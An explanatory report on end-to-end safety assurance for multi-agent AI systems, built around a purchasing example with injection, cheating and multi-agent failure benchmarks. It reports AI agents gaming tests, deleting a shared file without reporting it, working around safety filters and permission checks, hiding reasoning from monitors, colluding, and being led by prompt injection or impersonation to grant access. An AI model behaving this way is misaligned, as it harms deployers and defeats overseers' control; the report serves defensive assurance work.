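# End-to-end safety assurance for agentic AI systems: the model, the interactions between agents, and the environment

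## The parts of an agentic system and what assurance means

An agentic AI system is software in which a trained AI model, called the base model, works towards a goal over many steps, acting and taking in the results, whereas a simple chatbot returns one answer to one question. The base model only turns text into more text, so another program must act on its output to change anything in the world. The harness, which many engineers call scaffolding, is the software around the model that feeds it information, runs its tool calls and enforces limits. The model and harness together make an agent. A deployed system may include several agents, their tools, stored memory and permissions, and the people who oversee them. Assurance means justified confidence, based on evidence that others can check, that such a system is safe enough for a stated use.

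Safety concerns harm from the system's own behaviour and security concerns harm from attackers, but agents make the two hard to separate. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) gives the example of an automated financial planner. An incorrect trade that loses a lot of money is a safety failure. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads and then follows as if its user had given them. If such an attack makes the planner send the money to a stranger's account, that is both a safety and a security failure.

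A company's purchasing department might, for example, use a system of three agents. An orchestrator agent takes requests from staff and assigns the work, a search agent reads suppliers' web pages and e-mails, and a payments agent can pay invoices. Four organisations are involved in the system. The model developer trained the base model and sells access to it. The agent developer, a software firm, built the three agents around that model. The platform provider, a cloud company, runs the servers that host the agents. The purchasing company uses the system and is therefore its deployer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) distinguishes the same roles in its guidance on agents and concludes that no single actor can ensure an agent's reliability and security.

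### One agent, step by step

Suppose a workshop manager asks for forty air filters at the best price, and the orchestrator assigns the search agent to find offers. The search agent's harness first assembles the context, the block of text that the model will process. The context contains the software firm's standing instructions, the task, a description of each available tool, and any notes from earlier jobs that look relevant. The model then produces a short plan and a structured request, such as one to fetch a supplier's price page.

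The request is still only text. The harness checks that the tool is on the agent's permitted list, fetches the page and adds its contents to the context. The model then runs again on the longer text. It may next request another page, or the e-mail in which the supplier quoted a discount. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final result or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money. The model may also request to save a note, for instance that this supplier takes 5% off orders above thirty units. The harness writes the note to a database and adds it to the context at the start of next month's search.

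Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, break the cycle into perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning. The record of one whole task is its trajectory, which they write as τ = (o₀:T, a₀:T₋₁, r₀:T₋₁), where o is the observations, a is the actions, r is the rewards (scores for how well the task is going) and T is the final step. The trajectory matters for safety because a small early error can lead to a harmful action later. For example, misreading a unit price may seem harmless at first but lead the agent to pay an incorrect invoice at the end of the task.

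According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), the harness adds at least memory to carry information from one call to the next and tools to act with. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives a stricter definition with four necessary parts and tests each by removing it. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops. Without a tool interface, the model can neither perceive nor change anything outside its context. Without context management, old tool outputs pile up and crowd out useful information. Without control mechanisms, nobody can tell whether the system did what it reports.

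De Macedo's test for that last part is that at least one control must work whether or not the model follows its instructions. Code in the payment tool that rejects payments over €500 would pass this test, but an instruction telling the payments agent never to exceed that amount would not. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a slightly different division of labour, in which the harness executes, stores, routes and logs, and limits what the agent can access, but does not evaluate the model's outputs. De Macedo's version is the safer design for an agent with access to a bank account.

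The loop also explains why prompt injection is possible. The manager's request and the supplier's web page reach the model as text in the same context. A harness can label which is which, but models treat those labels as binding only some of the time.

### A second agent, and two protocols

Once the search agent has found an offer and the goods have arrived, the orchestrator needs the payments agent to settle the invoice. This involves two kinds of connection, each with a common industry standard. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools, which Allegrini and colleagues call a vertical connection. Agent2Agent (A2A) carries work from one agent to another, which they call a horizontal connection.

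In MCP, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains it, the host is the application the user works with, and a client inside it connects to a server that offers tools and data. The foundation now houses both protocols. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the July 2026 version, describes a tool call as a request that names the method, the tool and its arguments. The request also includes the client's identity, since this version abolished sessions. Two details matter for safety. The tool's name is in a header, so a gateway can block calls to the payment tool without parsing the rest of the message. A server can also reply that it needs more input, in which case the client asks the user and resends the call with the answer attached. A payment tool could use this to ask for confirmation.

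Google released A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the four objects that the protocol standardises. An Agent Card states what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A Task is the unit of work and has an identifier and a state, such as "working" or "completed". Messages carry text, files or data. An Artifact is the task's output, here perhaps a payment receipt. The protocol is designed for agents that are opaque to each other, so the orchestrator can see that the payment task is "completed" but cannot see the payments agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

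Opacity matters a great deal when the other agent belongs to a supplier, but less when one firm has built both agents and can inspect each. A protocol also does not ensure that the content it carries is correct, since a well-formed task can specify the wrong payment. Some systems use no protocol between agents. For example, Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, can start subagents that run inside a single session and report only to the agent that started them.

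### Three levels, with blurred edges

Suppose the purchasing system pays €9,000 into the wrong account. The model may have miscopied the account number or made one up. That is a failure at the model level, which covers how the base model behaves given its input. Or the search agent may have passed on bank details from an unverified e-mail, and the orchestrator may then have forwarded those details to the payments agent as confirmed. Every model output could be reasonable in this case, and the fault lies at the agent-to-agent level, which covers the information and authority that agents pass to each other. Or a criminal may have broken into the supplier's mailbox and sent a convincing notice of new bank details. That is a failure at the agent-environment level, which covers what agents can read and change in their surroundings: files, websites, databases, payment systems and people.

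The three levels help to identify causes and who could have prevented them, but not every component fits a single level. The harness is the most obvious example. It composes the model's input, passes messages between agents and controls which tools run, so a defect in it can appear at any level. The line between harness and model is also uncertain. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that developers reportedly optimise some models, including Claude, for particular harnesses during training. Such a model may behave differently in another firm's harness, for reasons that neither firm can see alone.

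Memory moves between levels too. Notes that persist across sessions are stored outside the model, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains, and the harness puts them back into the context when they seem relevant. A stored note is part of the environment, where anyone with access to the database can alter it, and it becomes model input when the harness adds it to the context. If the search agent writes the note and the payments agent reads it, the note is also a message between agents, although no message protocol will record it.

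Qi and colleagues list approval and takeover channels among the parts of an agent, next to memory and tools. Most designers treat the person who approves payments as a safeguard, but this person also gives the agent instructions, and the agent can mislead them. If the approval screen shows a summary that the payments agent wrote, the approver is checking the agent's account of the payment, which may differ from the payment itself. Casper and Mindermann recommend approval gates for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and add that the design must guard against overload and against people's habit of trusting automated output.

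Even the difference between a tool and an agent can shift. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* says that an agent might offer some of its skills as if they were plain MCP tools. If a supplier replaces its sales mailbox with a sales agent, the search agent's correspondence with that supplier moves from the environment level to the agent-to-agent level, even though the supplier's motives haven't changed.

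### Claim, argument and evidence

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long had to justify confidence in systems that can kill people. They state a claim about the system, gather evidence, and argue that the evidence supports the claim. A safety case is a full written account of the claim, evidence, and argument for one use of the system in one setting.

Suppose the claim is that the purchasing system pays only accounts that the finance department has confirmed. The evidence could be a test in which the payment tool rejected two thousand requests that named other accounts. The argument linking this evidence to the claim is that only this tool holds the banking credentials, and it uses ordinary code to check every request against finance's list, so no text from the model can send money to an account that isn't on the list. Writing out the argument also makes clear that it depends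 on who can change the list. If the orchestrator has permission to add suppliers, the claim is false even though the test results are correct.

A benchmark score can support a safety argument but can't replace it. Suppose a model resists 95% of injected instructions on some test. If the search agent meets a hundred such attacks in a year, that suggests about five will succeed, but only if real attackers write the same sort of attack as the test's designers, and they have good reason not to. The score also doesn't show how much harm a successful attack would do, which depends on what the agent has permission to do. A compliance checklist falls short in another way, because it can truthfully record that logging is on and that a human approves each payment even when the approver is clicking through three hundred requests a day.

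*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that assurance is a structured argument, more than a collection of tests or documents, and explains why agents make it harder to provide. Traditional assurance cases assume that the system and the evidence about it stay fairly stable, and that changes come slowly enough for people to manage. An agentic system can change through a new prompt, a new tool or an updated model, and AI tools may have produced some of the evidence about it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that the older industries could rely on well-specified boundaries and known failure modes.

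A more basic difficulty is identifying the system that the evidence is about. A firm can name its model and version in one line, but it has no standard way to describe the rest of the system, including the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* finds provisions relevant to the harness in the EU's AI Act and in AI laws in Colorado and South Korea, but none that prescribes a shared record of it.

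### Why testing a model is not testing a system

In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in different harnesses to measure how much difference the rest of the system makes. They wrote 128 cases, each pairing an ordinary task with a malicious instruction planted in something the agent would come across, such as a document, a plug-in's description or a configuration guide. The agents worked in sealed environments with simulated services, and each combination of model and harness ran every case three times. Four models ran in all three harnesses. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the attack succeeded.

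| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 37.3 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 12.6 | 23.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 55.2 | 65.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 26.8 | 14.8 |

GLM-5.2 was more than four times as vulnerable in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. It was the safest of the four models in Nanobot but only the third safest in OpenClaw, so a buyer who chose a model based on results from one harness could choose wrongly for another. The model still matters, since Kimi K2.6 was the least safe in every harness, though only by a very small margin in Hermes.

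Another AI model, GPT-5.4, graded the runs. On a sample of 360, its verdicts on attack success matched fixed automatic checks about 90% of the time. Errors at that rate could shift a figure by several points, but could hardly account for the 42-point gap between GLM-5.2's results in OpenClaw and Nanobot. Bai and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because the harnesses differ in how they present the source and authority of content, but they note that individual trajectories do not prove this.

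Their other measurements show what a test of the bare model, which has no settings to change or memory to corrupt, would miss. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 explicitly identified a security risk in 92.2% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 54.7%, so in at least 46.9% of runs the agent identified a risk and the attack still succeeded. A test that scored only risk recognition would have rated this model highly. In Nanobot, attacks on the same model left lasting traces in memory, settings or other stored state in 18.8% of runs, more often than they achieved their immediate aim. In all three harnesses, the most vulnerable phase was configuration, where attacks changed security settings during authorised work.

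The harness also keeps changing after the test. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* observes that developers revise harness code much faster than they retrain models, and that one update can change the agent's behaviour by altering the available tools or the stopping rule, even when the model stays the same.

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI), argues that a high ranking on a public leaderboard does not show that a system is fit to deploy. It says evaluators should access the system the way its users do, with its tools, filters and memory faithfully reproduced and its live connections sealed off. For the purchasing system, that means testing a copy of all three agents with their accumulated notes, a mailbox of realistic supplier e-mails, some of them hostile, and a payment tool that behaves like the bank's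 but moves no money. It also means comparing what the agents report with what they did, and accepting "invoice paid" in the final message only if the test ledger shows the payment.

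## What can be shown about the base model on its own

The same base model may run inside thousands of systems, and only its developer can retrain it, study its training data or test a version without the usual safety training. It is therefore worth collecting evidence about the model once and sharing it with the people who build those systems, even though it can't show whether a particular system is safe. This evidence covers what harm the model can do, how it tends to behave when nobody has asked it to misbehave, and how reliably it ranks its user's instructions above text it merely reads.

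Developers publish such evidence in system cards, reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), from September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share one set of trained weights. Fable, the public version, has extra filters that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters and is available to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for version 5.2. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead, so a figure reported for Fable 5.1 may reflect the combined behaviour of both models and the filter.

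### What the model could do

To measure a dangerous capability, developers set the model hard tasks and count its successes. They often use a "helpful-only" variant, which has had less training to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. In one of Anthropic's tests, such a variant of Mythos 5.1 ran a multi-week campaign on simulated social media to depress turnout for a political candidate, while the simulation banned accounts and limited how often they could post. The fully trained model refused the task, but the variant's median score over eight attempts at the hardest level was 29.5 out of 32, up from 24.0 for Mythos 5. Anthropic called the result inconclusive for its higher threshold of manipulation risk, partly because the scores had nearly reached the test's ceiling and partly because Claude played the people the campaign was trying to persuade.

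In biology, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a later exercise with teams of scientists. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, but no team's report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the higher threshold, for new weapons, but objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what number would have crossed it. The objection is fair, because a buyer can do little with a rising score unless the developer has said in advance what it would mean.

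Cyber capability is the most relevant capability for an ordinary business system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of an OpenAI model, reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on simulated attacks, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also found a flaw in an up-to-date phone that let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. Read-only access to the supplier database would therefore be a firm limit on the purchasing company's search agent only if the database software had no flaw that a model this capable could find and exploit.

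With capability tests, it is much easier to show that a model can do a task than that it cannot. One success proves that it can, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. Deployers, however, would like to rely on the claim that the model cannot do the task.

### Which text the model obeys

Prompt injection tests measure how often an agent follows planted instructions. The security firm Gray Swan built one such benchmark with British and American government institutes. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from public competitions because they worked against several models. Anthropic reports that an attacker's chance of success against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% in one attempt and 1.0% within fifteen. The fifteen-attempt figure was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and between 24% and 53% for most models from other companies. OpenAI describes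 GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

A fixed set of attacks shows little about an attacker who adapts. Anthropic therefore also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves by trial and error. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios and then let it make 200 attempts at each one. A stronger version had longer training and more varied attacks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded against each model with extended reasoning on. The last column gives the results with Anthropic's probes added, which check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

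| Model | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26 | 56.87 | 12.80 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70 | 86.87 | 34.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68 | 90.93 | 18.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30 | 19.47 | 15.76 |

Opus 5 had the second-best result against the first attacker and the worst against the stronger one. The success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model, so a developer who quotes a success rate without describing the attacker tells the buyer very little. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker's conditions far more generous than real ones, since a real attacker doesn't know the target system in advance and risks detection with every attempt. That may well be right for many systems, but the number of attempts an attacker gets and the chance of detection depend on the deployer, and the model developer can only make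 assumptions about them.

The Fable 5.1 row includes answers from another model. In the stronger test, about 64% of the requests went to Opus 4.8 because the cybersecurity filter had blocked them. Every successful attack came through one of those answers, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A filter against misuse had passed work to a model that was easier to hijack. However, Fable 5.1 may have faced an easier test, because the filter did not divide the requests at random and may have diverted those with the most dangerous attacks. The result is therefore not enough to conclude that Fable 5.1 alone is almost immune.

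### Why good behaviour in conversation does not carry over to action

Agent-SafetyBench, a 2024 benchmark, separated content safety (the text a model writes) from behavioural safety (what it does with tools). *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites the benchmark's results for sixteen popular agents, which scored 68.4% on content safety and 30.4% on behavioural safety. None scored above 60% overall.

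One reason for such a gap is that harmful text is usually recognisable from the text alone, whereas the harm in an action often depends on facts outside the request. The instruction "Pay invoice 1042" looks harmless, but following it does harm if the company paid that invoice yesterday. Bensalem and colleagues generalise this point. In their example, a care robot plans to visit three rooms, and the plan follows both its instructions and the home's rules, but one room has closed for a clinical procedure. No check of the plan's wording could reveal the closure, because that information comes from observing the building. They conclude that no single safeguard can certify both the plan and its execution, though they acknowledge that the benchmark results are consistent with this conclusion but do not prove it. A capable agent can close part of the gap by checking the facts before it acts, for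 instance by looking at the ledger before it pays, but only a test that involves acting can measure its tendency to check.

Testing whether a model refuses harmful questions would also miss bad habits it learned in training. Developers train agents by rewarding completed tasks, and the reward can teach behavior they did not intend. Anthropic found that some of its computer-use exercises had rewarded Mythos 5.1 for guessing login credentials, and that related cheating then appeared in exercises the model had never trained on.

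Recent models score much better than those of 2024, though the tests have changed in form. In conversation, Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of 300 improper requests about elections. As a coding agent it refused 90.3% of malicious requests, and when operating a computer it refused 85.71% of 112 harmful tasks. The tests use different requests, so the drop from 99.67% to 85.71% is only a rough indication that safe behavior is still harder to achieve when a model acts than when it talks. The results for Opus 5 are a clearer reason not to treat refusal as a single trait. Of the four Claude models that Anthropic compared, it refused the smallest share of malicious coding requests (83.6%) but the largest share of harmful computer tasks (93.75%).

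All of these figures concern users who ask for something harmful. The purchasing company's staff mostly ask for air filters, so how the agent behaves when a shortcut or an obstacle appears during an ordinary task matters more to them.

### Cheating and overstepping

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. A second AI model checks the whole trajectory, including the tested model's reasoning, for such behaviour. AISI's testers repeatedly corrected this monitor to reduce false alarms, but it can still miss cases, so they treat the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards institute, has people confirm each case its review tool finds. It also warns that its figures describe what the tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

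The amount of cheating found in a test depends heavily on how hard the testers look for it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an experiment with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Cheating accounted for 37.1% of the tasks that the models passed under ordinary instructions, whereas NIST had found it in 0.3% of the logs it reviewed from a similar exercise. The percentages have different denominators, but that can't explain a gap this large. Models searched the web for published solutions and read answer files from the test machinery. Excluding the cheated passes lowered the average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

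Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% with the strictest wording, which included a list of forbidden behaviour and a threat of automatic failure. Eight models still passed by cheating, and four cheated more when given the instructions. The cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test machinery. Writing "do not exceed your authority" into an agent's instructions can help, but this experiment gives deployers no reason to rely on it.

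In December 2026 Gray Swan began publishing comparable results for many models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks. The cheating benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

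Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%. Google's newer Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, the four open-weight models ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 reached 50.9%. Claude Opus 5, which had refused more harmful computer tasks than any other Claude model in Anthropic's comparison, cheated in 14.1% of runs.

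The test can establish large differences between models, because all of them faced the same scenarios and sampling error could not plausibly explain the gap between 62.8% and 4%. It gives much weaker evidence about the order of models with similar scores. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and repeating each scenario five times does little to narrow it, since the repeats measure how consistent an agent is in that scenario, not how it would behave in others. The average can also hide where an agent cheats. An agent that cheats every time in one scenario out of 25 and never in the rest would score 4%, as would one that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. A deployer could design around only the first agent's weakness. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps to tell such cases apart.

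The 0.8% rate also doesn't predict how often the purchasing system will cheat, because the scenarios offer an opportunity to cheat and nobody knows how often the purchasing company's tasks do. Nor does the rate measure severity, since deleting a colleague's file and paying a stranger could each count as one cheating run. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but this prevents outsiders from judging how realistic the test is. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to some of the same developers.

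A good score on cheating does not imply a good score on injection either, so a buyer has to look up each separately. According to Faisal, Google's newest models trailed OpenAI's and Anthropic's on cheating but were among the strongest on the tracker's injection benchmark.

Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases the model started subagents with their permission checks disabled. In every case it was trying to finish the user's task, and together the cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses monitored. If the purchasing system made 5,000 model calls a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean one such event every two days. The true rate could be far lower, and Anthropic's staff do different work, so the calculation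 mainly shows why a deployer needs to multiply any published rate by its own volume.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in deployment. This problem applies most directly to tests of a model's tendencies. In capability tests, the corresponding concern is sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability.

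A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the model recognises the test in a share *a* of runs, and misbehaves at rate *r*₁ when it does and *r*₂ when it does not. The testers then measure

*m* = *a* · *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) · *r*₂.

In the worst case the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, so *r*₁ = 0 and *r*₂ = *m* / (1 − *a*). If the measured rate is 1% and the model recognises half of the tests, its rate when unaware is 2%. If it recognises 95% of them, the rate is 20%. The same published figure can therefore correspond to very different behaviour in deployment, and testers cannot tell which to expect without knowing *a*.

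Testers estimate *a* by reading the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like an evaluation". In one such study, described in Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data much less often than its predecessor but noted much more often that it was under evaluation. The improvement may be real, or may partly reflect better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra is an earlier version of the model that leads Gray Swan's ranking. Apollo's result doesn't discredit the 0.8% figure, but it is a good reason to report an awareness figure with it.

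The estimate is also limited because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. A low count of remarks about testing is therefore reassuring only if the model tends to write such thoughts down. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

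Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from good results more than from bad ones. A model that cheats in 62.8% of runs has shown a tendency to cheat whether or not it recognised the test, though some models may take more liberties when they believe that nothing is real. A good result is evidence of good behaviour only to the extent that a badly behaved model would have produced a different one. Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's use of the model is valuable because the work was real and the model had less reason to suspect a test.

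### What a developer could hand downstream

Carmakers buy many parts from suppliers who don't know which car a part will go into. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, lets suppliers develop such a part as a "safety element out of context". The supplier states its assumptions about how the part will be used, develops the part to fit them, and shows that it is safe if the assumptions hold. A chip maker might assume that a separate circuit will reset the chip whenever it stops responding. The carmaker must then check that its design includes such a circuit. If it doesn't, the carmaker has to change the car, get the part changed, or show that the difference is harmless.

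A base model is in much the same position, and its developer could hand over a similar package containing a claim, the evidence for it, and the assumptions of use under which the claim applies. The probabilistic assume-guarantee contract from Bensalem and colleagues is a suitable form for this. Under such a contract, the component delivers guarantee *Γ* with probability *p* if its surroundings satisfy assumption *A*. How these contracts combine across a whole system is a separate problem.

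For the purchasing system, the guarantee might be that a malicious instruction in a supplier's e-mail makes the search agent pass on false bank details in fewer than 1% of cases. The developer of a model like Fable 5.1 could attach these assumptions of use:

1. The harness keeps the developer's injection probes on and records which model answered each request. The guarantee covers only answers from the named version.
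2. Neither supplier text nor model output can add or change a bank account that the payments agent is able to pay. Only the finance department can do so, through a separate system.
3. If a permission check fails or does not respond, the harness stops the task, and no agent can start another agent with fewer checks than its own.

Each assumption addresses a weakness that Anthropic measured or observed. Assumption 1 reflects the attacks that succeeded through Opus 4.8, and the drop from 56.87% to 12.80% when the probes were on. Assumption 2 limits the damage when an injection succeeds. It also matters because Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify, and a fraudulent supplier would make such a claim. Assumption 3 comes from cases of broken permission checks and unchecked subagents in staff use. The software firm and the purchasing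 company can test all the assumptions without access to the model's weights. To test assumption 3, for example, they could switch off the permission service in a copy of the system and see whether the task stops.

The probability is harder to supply. When *n* independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure. In Anthropic's browser tests, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios with its strongest safeguards on. Counting each scenario as one test, that supports an upper limit of about 2.7%, and only for attacks resembling those tested. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating such limits from runs that are not independent, and keeping the limits valid as conditions change, as open problems.

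A developer without a reliable *p* could still usefully share its assumptions, because the software firm could check whether its system meets them. For example, an orchestrator with permission to add suppliers would break assumption 2. The firm could then withdraw the permission, or keep it and produce its own evidence that the orchestrator will not add a fraudulent account.

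## How agents fail and are kept safe when they work together

When the search agent reports a price to the orchestrator, the orchestrator usually receives only the report, not the web page the price came from. Many failures between agents start when one agent relies on another in this way, and they can happen even if every model did well in its own tests.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures between agents by the agents' goals. The failure is miscoordination when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, conflict when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and collusion when agents cooperate where they should compete, for instance in a market. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that some risks depend less on goals than on incompetence or vulnerability. Spreading errors, growing authority and malicious messages are mostly risks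 of this sort, and the classification covers them under risk factors such as network effects and multi-agent security.

### Failures that need no attacker

Suppose the search agent overlooks a delivery charge and reports the wrong supplier as the cheapest. The orchestrator receives a confident one-line answer without the page that would expose the mistake, and the system treats the choice of supplier as settled from then on.

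Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied how groups of agents handle such errors. They ran 7,300 tasks in which agents debated questions in medicine, finance, coding and other fields, and analysed 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. They also compared failed debates with 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in both, at 35%. But agents stuck to a wrong framing of the problem in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones, and agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, since a debate that ends in a wrong answer must have left some error uncorrected. The equal rate of reasoning errors is more informative because it suggests that the successful groups made as many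 mistakes but caught them.

Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference to the failure rate, and neither did assigning explicit roles. Letting the agents look up evidence cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions. The study used fairly small open-weight models and measured accuracy rather than harm, but the purchasing company could reasonably conclude that the orchestrator needs access to the supplier's page more than it needs a fourth agent. The orchestrator's own mistakes also matter, since *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) attributes 18–29% of failures in the systems it examined to orchestrators and planners, whose errors may not show until much later in the task.

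A simple model from *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows how much an orchestrator that checks agents' work could reduce failures. Suppose *n* agents do separate subtasks, each makes an error with probability *p*, and any uncaught error spoils the result. Without a check, the chance of failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is at most *n* times that of a single agent. If the orchestrator catches a share *d* of the errors, the chance falls to 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ. With three agents, a 2% error rate and an orchestrator that catches 75% of errors, it falls from 5.9% to 1.5%. The model assumes that errors are independent, which is optimistic when all the agents run on the same base model, because they may share its blind spots.

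The paper also quotes "error amplification" factors from earlier work, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centrally coordinated ones. In the model above, a factor of 17.2 would require at least eighteen agents, so the figure may measure something else. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) uses the term both for a ratio of error rates and for the extra computation that coordination failures cause, so readers may need to check which one a quoted factor measures.

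Miscoordination can stop a task even when no agent makes a factual error. In a deadlock, for example, the payments agent might wait for the orchestrator to confirm delivery while the orchestrator waits for a payment receipt before it updates the order. Allegrini and colleagues describe a related problem, circular delegation, in which agent A hands a task to agent B and B hands it back.

Agents can also keep working without making progress. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, told two agents to reply to each other's messages with thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested, and one of them set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. In another test, an agent treated its own messages in a shared channel as if a second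 copy of itself had written them, and began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy's. Both tests used few resources, but neither task had a stopping rule outside the model.

Agents can conflict even when none of them is faulty. If filters are scarce, the purchasing agents of two branches might each order double to be safe, leaving a third branch with none. Both agents would be doing what their managers wanted. Hammond and colleagues point out more generally that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge. In this case, the company needs a rule for sharing scarce stock, and model training cannot replace that rule.

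Collusion is harder to recognise because it looks like cooperation. Suppliers' sales agents might all keep prices high after learning that their rivals match any discount, without exchanging any messages about it. *Institutional AI* (2026) studies collusion between language-model agents in a simulated market where firms choose how much to produce. It cites Idowu and colleagues' list of remedies drawn from human institutions, which includes sanctions, audits and leniency for whistleblowers. It also notes that harmful collusion is difficult to tell from useful cooperation.

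*Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that, without being told to, warned another agent that a researcher had been asking both of them to move files. The second agent then stopped complying with the requests. Their owner would welcome that agreement, but not a similar one between the payments agent and a reviewer agent to overlook small discrepancies. Hammond and colleagues list collusion as a risk for safety schemes in which one AI system checks another.

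### Borrowed authority and messages that travel

The search agent in the purchasing system cannot pay anyone, but it can send a message asking the payments agent to settle an invoice. If the payments agent uses its own bank access to fulfil any agent's request, every agent that can message it can in effect make payments. Allegrini and colleagues call this privilege escalation through a proxy. No entry in the permissions database has changed, so a permissions audit would not detect it.

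*Agents of Chaos* shows that agents may need little persuasion to carry out such a request. The study ran six agents on OpenClaw, four with Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Each had persistent memory, e-mail and access to a shared chat server, and could run commands on its own virtual machine. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them fail. The agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners, as long as the requests did not look harmful.

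One researcher impersonated an agent's owner by copying the owner's display name. In the original channel, the agent detected that the user ID was different and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, where it had no record of the mismatch, it accepted the researcher as its owner. It then deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the researcher administrative access.

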